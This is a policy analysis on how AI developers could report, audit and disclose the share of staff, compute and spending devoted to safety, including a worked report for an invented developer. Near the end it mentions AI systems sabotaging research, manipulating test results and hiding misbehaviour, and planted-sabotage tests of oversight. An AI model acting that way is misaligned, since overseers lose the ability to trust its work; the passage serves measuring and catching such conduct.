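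With a separate line for mixed work, the invented developer would report 5 per cent as safety and 3 per cent as mixed, so readers would know that the safety share was between 5 and 8 per cent. Under Anthropic's rule, which counts evenly mixed compute as capability work, the developer would report only the 5 per cent. The mixed line stops being informative if it grows too large. If the company put $400 million of ordinary training there, readers would know only that the safety share was between 5 and 45 per cent.

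Job-level records work best when researchers must state each job's purpose before it runs. If the company renamed its spam team in December, eleven months of records would still carry the old name. An auditor could also use the records to recalculate the share for any week or year. But the records can't prove that a stated purpose was true. Similarly, the Chinese invoices made it hard to invent an expense, but not to put a real one in the wrong category. Publishing all safety research would give outsiders a better chance of spotting a false purpose.

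Staff time is harder to record than compute, and surveys are a poor substitute for records. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how staff used a model, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, the level of detail in its questions and their framing. A survey asking researchers how much of their week they spend on safety could have the same faults, and researchers might also give the answer they think their employer wants.

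Outside checks can cover every kind of distortion, but they have limits. Firms in the Chinese programme relabelled spending even though they had to pass a special audit to join. Chen and colleagues argue that relabelling would have been even easier if the authorities had spread their attention over every firm with an R&D tax credit. This is encouraging for AI, where auditors would have only a few large developers to examine.

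The public must also be able to trust the auditor's conclusion. When METR assessed the speed of Anthropic's research in October 2026, it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. An auditor of a safety share could avoid much of this conflict by publishing only the reported figure, the corrected figure and how much spending it had moved between categories.

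Whistleblowers can provide information missing from the records. An engineer on the renamed spam team would know that the job had not changed, but perhaps only a few people in the finance department would know that the company had taken $100 million out of the R&D total. California's protection for staff who manage the risk of critical incidents might not cover those people, so a law on safety spending would need to protect them as well. It would also need clear definitions, because an employee can hardly report a figure as false if the rules let the company count almost anything as safety spending.

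## Public disclosure or confidential reports to a regulator

An auditor can check a developer's safety share even if the developer doesn't publish it, so a disclosure law also has to specify who receives the figure and in how much detail.

### What rivals and attackers could learn

A published table of compute by research team would show rivals which research a developer is prioritizing. If the compute for one training method tripled in a quarter, a competitor could shift its own compute to that method before the developer released a model that used it. Total compute would help rivals estimate how large a model the developer could train next.

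Details about security staff would be more useful to thieves. If a developer reported that eight people guard its model weights, all in one time zone, an attacker would know when to try to steal them. A developer can avoid this by reporting security staff only as part of a larger total.

A single percentage reveals much less, unless the developer also publishes the amount of compute used for safety work. If that work takes 60 units and 6 per cent of the total, anyone can work out that the total is 1,000 units. Frequent percentages can also reveal timing. If safety teams use a steady 60 units a week and the published share drops from 6 to 4 per cent, the total has risen to 1,500 units, and rivals could guess that a large training run has begun. An annual average would hide the date, so weekly figures are better reported to an auditor or regulator than published.

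IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical risks of publishing data on AI research manageable. It argues that most leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the general technical measures, and that the public interest in what each company is doing outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs. The argument is stronger for an annual safety share, because that figure would not reveal any technique a rival could copy.

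### The case for publication

A regulator can fine a developer or demand changes, but publication also informs people who can influence developers in other ways. Safety researchers could compare the share each developer devotes to safety before choosing an employer. Business customers could ask about a falling share before renewing a contract, and investors could raise it at the annual meeting. Outside researchers could study whether developers with higher shares have fewer incidents. This pressure may be weak, since Anthropic's 6 per cent figure drew far less attention than its claim about automated research.

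Publication is also a check on the regulator. If confidential reports showed that a developer had halved its safety share, officials might do nothing because they lacked staff or because the government wanted the company to move faster. If only officials had the figures, they could also use them selectively against a company they disliked. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants federal regulation of frontier developers, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases "based on unspecified criteria". A published safety share would give outsiders one fact to compare with the official account of such decisions, though it would not explain them.

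### Existing confidential channels

In the EU, the AI Office can already request information about the resources behind a developer's evaluations. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, request only strictly necessary data, and store it securely. Article 55 applies these rules to what developers submit about systemic risk, so a developer can't easily refuse a request by calling the answer a trade secret. Journalists could request the documents under EU transparency law, but the Commission may withhold commercially sensitive material unless an overriding public interest justifies its release.

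California's confidential channel is narrower. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal model use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). State law exempts these summaries from public records requests. A developer could mention its safety staff in a summary, but the provision gives the Office no power to ask for a headcount or budget. According to IFP, the federal FRONTIER Act would create a similar channel to the Department of Commerce.

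The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power under Section 6(b) of its founding statute. It can order companies to file annual or special reports that answer questions about their business, conduct and management, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024, it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In September 2025, it used it again to ask seven companies about companion chatbots, including how the companies test for harm to children.

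The FTC could use the same power to ask each large frontier developer to report its safety staff, budget and compute, using the same definitions. Federal paperwork law generally requires the agency to get approval before sending identical questions to ten or more companies, but the FTC could cover the largest developers with fewer than ten. It may publish findings from the answers, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

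The formal demand that the FTC sent Anthropic in October 2026 covers the safety and security of its products, so it could include questions about the people who test and protect them. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public may not learn for some time whether it has asked any.

For a little over a year, the United States also had a reporting requirement specifically for frontier developers. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to tell the government about their training activities, their protection of model weights and the results of simulated attacks on their models. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

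The order did not require developers to report safety budgets or headcounts. In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which would also have covered other information on the safety and reliability of models. Officials could have used that category to ask about safety resources. The data on clusters would have helped them check a developer's total compute. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

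### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It did not assess safety investment, but it handled much of the data that a breakdown of safety investment would need. thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it saw, which can be compared with what reached the public:

| Subject | What METR saw | What the public learned |
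|---|---|---|
| Model progress | Test scores, including those of unreleased models | Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before |
| Staff | Headcount, credit for progress by person, surveys and about 15 interviews | Selected accounts and survey results |
| Compute | Training compute in many areas and spending on AI agents over time | Faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up |
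| Obstacles to further progress | Evidence on algorithms, compute and data | METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but was not confident |

Anthropic withheld a few items even from METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

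According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also defended the redactions by arguing that helping rivals speed up would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a better argument than commercial secrecy alone, because the public would share the harm. But it hardly applies to disclosing the share of resources a developer spends on safety, because rivals would learn nothing from that figure about what is driving the speed-up.

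Readers disagreed about the value of the remaining text. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and urged Congress to subpoena the full version. Brinsa was more critical, because METR controlled the conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. He quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) likewise reports that METR acknowledged the public version does not make the evidence transparent.

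METR's earlier reviews give readers some reason to trust it, because it has criticised Anthropic's work as well as approved it. In 2025, METR judged the redactions in an Anthropic risk report justified on balance. In May 2026, it concluded that a later Anthropic report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Readers still can't check the hidden evidence themselves.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but accepted that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic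 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

A safety report could mislead in the same way. If a developer announced a share of "more than 5 per cent" every year while the true figure fell from 12 per cent to 5.1 per cent, each announcement would be accurate. Publishing the exact figure would prevent this, and a reviewer with access to both versions could catch it.

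Anthropic has since agreed to better terms for METR under a separate arrangement. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what was redacted.

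Evaluators in the lowest of three tiers carry out only narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. NDTV also notes concern among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A regulator would not need an invitation from the developer, and the law rather than a contract would determine what it could publish.

Every extra recipient also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves had stolen a key to public AI models in March and run up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident gave attackers anything sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A government office that held compute breakdowns from every large developer would be a much more attractive target.

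### ARI and IFP on who should see the data

ARI and IFP both want more information about the automation of AI research, but they disagree about how to get it:

| | ARI | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Data on AI research | Compulsory confidential filings every quarter | Voluntary publication |
| Public information | Summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight; combined government reports | Most of the data, with exceptions for particularly sensitive details |
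| Legal duties to publish | Safety frameworks, test results, risk reports and the summaries above | Mainly information on risk management |

ARI models its filings on the reports that listed companies send to the SEC. A developer would also have to report a material change in how far it had automated its research within four business days. The law would protect trade secrets from freedom of information requests and prohibit punishing a developer merely for a truthful disclosure. ARI proposes publishing summaries in the safety category because it considers them less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest.

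The main measure in ARI's filings is the share of compute within each category of research that goes to autonomous AI work. This differs from the share of a developer's compute that goes to safety research. If one developer uses 60 units of compute for safety and another uses 6, and AI agents work autonomously with half of it in each case, both would report 50 per cent. A regulator would also need each category's total, which it could request when it wrote the detailed measurement rules.

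IFP would ask developers to publish how they divide compute between several stages of training, other research and serving customers, and how their research staffing changes over time. Safety has no separate line, so a developer could publish every item without revealing its safety share. But IFP also wants government guidelines to address how developers should divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. Officials would need a safety breakdown to tell whether a developer was following those guidelines.

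ARI's approach would produce more complete data because every covered developer would have to file. IFP's approach would let outsiders analyse the data directly, but a developer could leave out an embarrassing figure. A law could combine compulsory reporting of the safety share with publication, since ARI accepts public summaries on safety and IFP generally favours public disclosure.

### A tiered design

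Under a tiered design, each developer would publish its safety share once a year and explain how it was calculated. The regulator would receive the breakdown in confidence, including weekly figures and security staffing, and would publish totals for the industry. The public could follow each company's share over time, and the regulator could investigate why it changed.

Industry totals need care because there are so few developers. Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, publish safety shares of 4, 6 and 10 per cent. The regulator announces that together they used 1,000 units of research compute, including 60 for safety. C knows that it used 300 units itself, including 30 for safety, so A and B must have used 700, including 30 for safety. C can then solve:

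A + B = 700

0.04A + 0.06B = 30

C has learned that A's total research compute is 600 units and B's is 100, which the design was supposed to keep secret.

If the published shares were rounded to whole percentages, C could only narrow A's total to between 425 and 700 units. But rounding would also hide some changes, since a fall from 6.4 to 5.5 per cent would still appear as 6. With five developers, C could not solve the equations exactly, though outside estimates of rivals' compute might let it come close. The regulator could instead delay publishing the totals by a year or two, by which time a rival's compute figure would be much less useful.

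The law would also have to specify who approves redactions. If developers did, they could remove the parts of the method that matter most, such as how they classify mixed work. A better rule would let developers request redactions but require the regulator to decide on them and publish a list of what it agreed to withhold and why. The law could also guard against a passive regulator by requiring it to publish how many reports it had checked and how many figures it had made developers correct.

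Part of this design would be possible under existing US law. Developers can publish their shares voluntarily, as Anthropic did, and the FTC could order the confidential breakdowns and publish combined figures. Making every developer publish its own share would probably require a new law, because the FTC can't release a figure that qualifies as confidential commercial information.

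## What a standard report would contain

Readers can compare two developers' safety shares only if both counted the same things. Governments deal with the same problem in national R&D figures by using the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), whose definition of R&D has lasted for more than half a century. A standard safety report could borrow many of the manual's rules but would need its own definition of safety work.

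### What counts as research

The OECD defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of that knowledge. To qualify, a project must aim at new findings, start from original ideas, have an uncertain outcome or cost, follow a plan and budget, and produce results that others could reproduce. A project that fails still counts, so a developer could include research on a safety method that didn't work.

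The manual's borderline cases are the most useful part for AI. A routine blood test is not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug is. The right-hand column of this table suggests AI equivalents, which are not in the manual:

| Activity in the manual | Treatment | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype built to find improvements | Include | Small model trained to try out a new safety method |
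| New security technique | Include | New way to protect model weights |
| Clinical trials before a drug's approval | Include, by convention | Safety tests before a model's release |
| Routine tests, even by research staff | Exclude | Established test run on each new model |
| Routine compliance with regulations | Exclude | Filing incident reports |

Tests before release fit two categories that are treated in opposite ways. A standard report can avoid a dispute over where they belong by listing new safety research and routine safety testing on separate lines, since both are safety work.

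The five criteria establish whether work is research, but not whether it concerns safety. One of the OECD's examples of applied research is a study of how spammers operate, so a spam team could do research that has nothing to do with severe risks from AI. The report also needs a test of whether a project's main purpose is to make models less likely to cause serious harm. The developer should apply both tests to projects rather than teams, as the manual recommends for businesses.

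### The company, the year and the costs

The report should name every legal entity it covers. For R&D statistics, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses the smallest group of legal units that produces goods or services and has some autonomy over its current resources. At Alphabet, that might mean Google DeepMind rather than the whole group. The unit's total must then include chips it uses that its parent or a cloud company owns. Epoch AI's outside estimates likewise measure the compute each developer uses rather than what it owns.

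The report should cover the company's financial year, so that the totals match its audited accounts. Eurostat aims to publish preliminary R&D figures 11 months after the year ends and final figures after 20 months. A developer whose compute quadruples every year would have a very different research programme by then, so it should publish its safety report with its annual accounts.

Under the Frascati rules, a company's internal R&D spending includes running costs and purchases of long-lasting equipment. A developer that bought $4 billion of chips in December would report the full amount that year, even if the chips had barely been used. A safety report would do better to charge each project an average cost for every hour it uses a chip. Grants to outside researchers belong on a separate line, because the recipients would also report that research as their own.

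The OECD also has a rule for expensive equipment with two uses. If a country builds an experimental icebreaker that will also clear shipping lanes, only the extra cost of the experimental features counts as R&D. By analogy, a safety team that studies a commercial model should count the cost of its own experiments but not the cost of training the model. Otherwise, a developer could claim most of its training budget as safety spending by saying that it builds models to study their safety.

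Like outside grants, mixed work should have its own line.

### Counting staff

To count people who divide their week between safety and other work, statisticians use full-time equivalents instead of a headcount. UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE*, from the United Nations trade and development body, gives the calculation:

full-time equivalents = hours spent on R&D ÷ hours conventionally worked

In a safety report, the numerator would be hours spent on safety work. Ten researchers who each spend two days of a five-day week on safety would count as 4 full-time equivalents.

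Statistical offices apply the idea slightly differently. According to *Personell (R&D)*, the Basque statistical office, Eustat, counts anyone who spends at least 90 per cent of the working day on R&D as full-time, and anyone between roughly 10 and 90 per cent as a fraction. Statistics Finland's *R&D in full-time equivalents (FTE)* assumes a week of about 35 hours and includes overtime if the employer pays for it. A Finnish researcher paid for 50 hours a week could therefore count as about 1.4 people. AI researchers often work long hours, so a safety report should count nobody as more than one full-time person.

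A standard report also has to define which jobs count towards the safety headcount. Eurostat's R&D headcount includes research managers, technicians, clerical staff who serve research directly, and outside contributors who are fully integrated into the work. It excludes canteen staff and security guards, although their wages count towards R&D spending. Eurostat warns that headcounts are not fully comparable even though countries share a manual, because some leave out external staff. AI developers should therefore show contractors separately.

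### Metrics from research on automation

Many of the remaining items could come from the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed. Five rely on experiments, two on staff surveys, three on monitoring daily work and four on organisational records. The metrics closest to a safety budget are these:

| Metric | What the company would report | How it would collect the data |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | Existing accounts |
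| Researchers' time | Average and median percentage of time on each activity | Software that classifies what is on the screen |
| Staff | Researchers by team and seniority | Personnel records |
| Compute | Amounts for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI and customers | Automatic labels on cluster jobs and on logs of AI agents |

The capital share is meant to show whether AI agents are replacing researchers. If they are, spending should move from salaries to compute. Chan and colleagues warn that the share can also rise because a company starts a larger training run, pays more for chips or wastes them.

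None of these metrics gives a safety share by itself. The time-tracking categories, for example, include writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI-generated work. Software could recognise that a researcher was debugging code without determining whether the code was for a safety experiment or a new product. Each project therefore needs a label for its purpose, which staff would attach to their recorded hours and computing jobs.

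### A completed report

Larkfield is an invented developer with $10 billion of R&D spending, 3,000 full-time-equivalent research staff and 2.5 billion chip-hours of R&D compute. A chip-hour is one standard chip running for one hour. The average researcher costs $600,000 a year and the average chip-hour costs $3. This is the full version of its report. The public version could leave out the amounts of compute.

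**Larkfield safety investment report**

Entities: Larkfield and all subsidiaries that develop AI models. Period: financial year. Outside grants, not included below: $20 million.

| | Staff | Compute (million chip-hours) | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New safety research | 170 | 50 | 272 |
| Routine safety tests | 90 | 30 | 190 |
| Safeguards and monitoring of internal models | 100 | 20 | 138 |
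| All safety work | 360 | 100 | 600 |
| Mixed work | 450 | 250 | 1,050 |
| Capability and other work | 2,190 | 2,150 | 8,350 |
| Total R&D | 3,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Safety share | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| Share with all mixed work included | 27% | 14% | 16.5% |
| Safety share last year, restated | 9.5% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Larkfield also uses chips to screen for misuse in customers' requests. That compute serves customers and falls outside the R&D total, so the company would report it separately as a share of customer compute.

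### Why the report needs three shares

Larkfield could truthfully say that it gives 12, 6 or 4 per cent of its research resources to safety, depending on the measure. The 12 per cent figure is the share of staff, and it does not show that safety staff are short of chips. They have about 280,000 chip-hours each, compared with about 980,000 for capability staff. A headcount would not have shown that members of OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get compute.

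The compute share has the opposite weakness. It would barely change if Larkfield hired 100 more interpretability researchers who ran only small experiments.

The spending share combines the two, but it can change when neither of them does. Compute makes up 75 per cent of Larkfield's R&D spending, and staff and other costs make up 25 per cent. Safety receives 4 per cent of the compute costs and 12 per cent of the rest:

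0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 6%

If compute grew to 90 per cent of spending and safety kept the same share of each resource, the result would be:

0.90 × 4% + 0.10 × 12% = 4.8%

The spending share would fall by a fifth even though safety teams had kept their share of both people and chips. Publishing the capital share beside the three safety shares would let readers see why.

The shares can also move in different directions. Between the two years in Larkfield's report, safety's share of staff and spending rose while its share of compute fell slightly. A company that published only its spending share could present such a year as an improvement without disclosing that the compute share had fallen.

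Automation may make the staff share less meaningful. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work and comparing the answers from safety teams with those from other teams. If AI made Larkfield's safety staff 1.5 times as productive and everyone else 3 times as productive, safety's 12 per cent of the staff would do only about 6 per cent of the work. Researchers' estimates of their own speedup are subjective, so they are better as a note beside the staff share than as a correction to it.

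### Past figures and the signed statement

Last year, Larkfield reported safety spending of $350 million out of $5 billion, or 7 per cent. That included $75 million for moderating ordinary product content, which this year's definition excludes. Under the new definition, the share rose from 5.5 per cent last year to 6 per cent this year. Without the correction, it would appear to have fallen from 7 per cent.

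A developer should restate past figures after it buys or sells a research unit or corrects a significant error. The report should show the old figure, the restated figure and the reason for the change. Eurostat's practice is a reasonable model, since Eurostat lets countries revise their R&D data whenever necessary but requires them to explain any substantial revision.

The chief executive and finance chief should sign the report, as they already must for the annual reports of companies listed in the United States. Their statement of method should cover:

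- the definitions of safety work and mixed work, with examples of projects near the boundary;
- any entities, contractors or chips that the report leaves out;
- who assigned the project codes, and how many codes changed after the work began;
- how the company estimated any figure that it did not measure;
- every change of method since the previous year.

### Checking each line

Most of the evidence would come from records that a developer already keeps:

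| Line | Records | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Payroll, contracts and project codes | Match total staff to payroll, then interview a sample about what they did |
| Compute | Cluster job logs and cloud bills | Match total chip-hours to the bills, then reclassify a random sample of jobs |
| Spending | Ledger and invoices | Trace a sample of costs to suppliers and projects |
| Mixed work | Project plans and results | Have two reviewers classify projects without seeing the company's labels |
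| Last year's figures | Old records and the new definitions | Repeat the calculation |

The auditor can also check the lines against each other. Larkfield's 360 safety staff should cost about $216 million and their 100 million chip-hours about $300 million. That leaves $84 million of its claimed $600 million for other costs, such as outside testers. If the company had claimed $900 million, the auditor would ask for invoices for the additional $300 million.

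Chan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify figures that companies collect themselves. They suggest that third parties corroborate the results, or that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of the data under a standard procedure. Staff surveys are well suited to outside collection, because employees may answer a stranger more frankly than they would answer their manager.

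### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is an independent party's check that a figure follows the stated rules. ISAE 3000, the international standard for checking information other than historical financial accounts, defines two levels of assurance.

For limited assurance, the auditor mainly questions staff, compares figures and follows up on anything odd. The auditor then concludes only that they found nothing to suggest that the report is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance requires much more evidence, including tests of the company's controls and of individual records. The auditor can then state that the report is correct in all material respects, though this is not a guarantee and the auditor could still miss a well-hidden fraud.

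At Larkfield, a limited review might confirm that the staff total matches payroll and that managers can explain the fall in compute share. Reasonable assurance would also require the auditor to reclassify enough jobs and projects to support the 4, 6 and 12 per cent figures. It would be sensible to require reasonable assurance for the totals immediately, but only limited assurance for the safety lines in the first year or two, while companies and auditors learn to apply the definitions.

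The auditor must also decide how large an error must be to matter. An error of $100 million is only 1 per cent of Larkfield's R&D spending, so an auditor of the whole budget might let it pass, but it is a sixth of the company's safety spending. The threshold should be based on safety spending, for example 5 per cent of it, which is $30 million for Larkfield.

Accounting firms know how to test payrolls and invoices, but few accountants could tell whether an experiment on a model's internal workings served safety or capability. Evaluation groups such as METR can make that judgment but have less expertise in auditing accounts. A joint team would work best, with the accounting firm responsible for the totals and AI specialists for the classification. Illinois's annual auditors could take on the job from 2028 if the state added it to their duties.

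### The likely cost

There are no known cost figures for a report of this kind, but climate reporting offers a rough comparison. In its 2022 climate disclosure proposal, the SEC estimated that checking a large company's greenhouse gas figures would have a median cost of about $110,000 a year for limited assurance and $175,000 for reasonable assurance. Checking AI safety work would cost more at first, because the methods are new and specialists would have to review technical projects.

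For Larkfield, a deliberately generous estimate might be:

| Task | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording staff time | 10 minutes a month for each of 3,000 people | About $2 million |
| Preparing the report | Five full-time staff at average research pay | $3 million |
| Reasonable assurance | Ten times the climate estimate | $1.75 million |

The total is nearly $7 million, which is 0.07 per cent of Larkfield's R&D spending and a little over 1 per cent of its safety spending. Setting up the job labels would add a one-off cost. The burden would be heavier for a developer with $200 million of R&D spending, which would save on time recording but might need much the same reporting staff and audit, at a cost of more than 2 per cent of its R&D spending. A shorter form for smaller developers would be reasonable.

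### Outcomes beside the spending lines

A standard report should also include a few measures of what the safety work achieved. The simplest is the number of safety tests planned and completed for each model, with reasons for any the company cancelled. Three of the metrics from Chan and colleagues would help measure how well the company supervises AI in its own research.

In the first, testers instruct an AI model to sabotage research in a controlled copy of the company's systems, and count how often the usual oversight catches it. If Larkfield's oversight caught 150 of 200 attempts last year and 170 of 200 this year, its detection rate rose from 75 to 85 per cent. The test shows whether the company could stop sabotage, but not whether its models would attempt it without being instructed to.

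The second is a count of real incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, for example by manipulating test results or hiding misbehaviour. For each one, the company would record what happened, how it found out, how severe the incident was and why it probably occurred. A raw count is easy to misread. If Larkfield recorded 20 incidents in 10 million agent tasks last year and 30 in 40 million this year, the count rose but the rate fell from 2 to 0.75 per million tasks. A company with poor monitoring would also report few incidents, so the count should always appear beside the detection rate.

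For the third, reviewers check random samples of AI-generated code, data analyses and training-run logs for defects. They record how severe each defect was, whether a person had reviewed the work, and whether anyone caught the defect before the company used the work. Chan and colleagues consider this harder to collect, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. Larkfield could begin with code, where defects are easier to define.

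If Larkfield's safety share fell because its evaluation team had found a cheaper method, readers could still see from these measures that the company had completed the planned tests and caught the planted sabotage.
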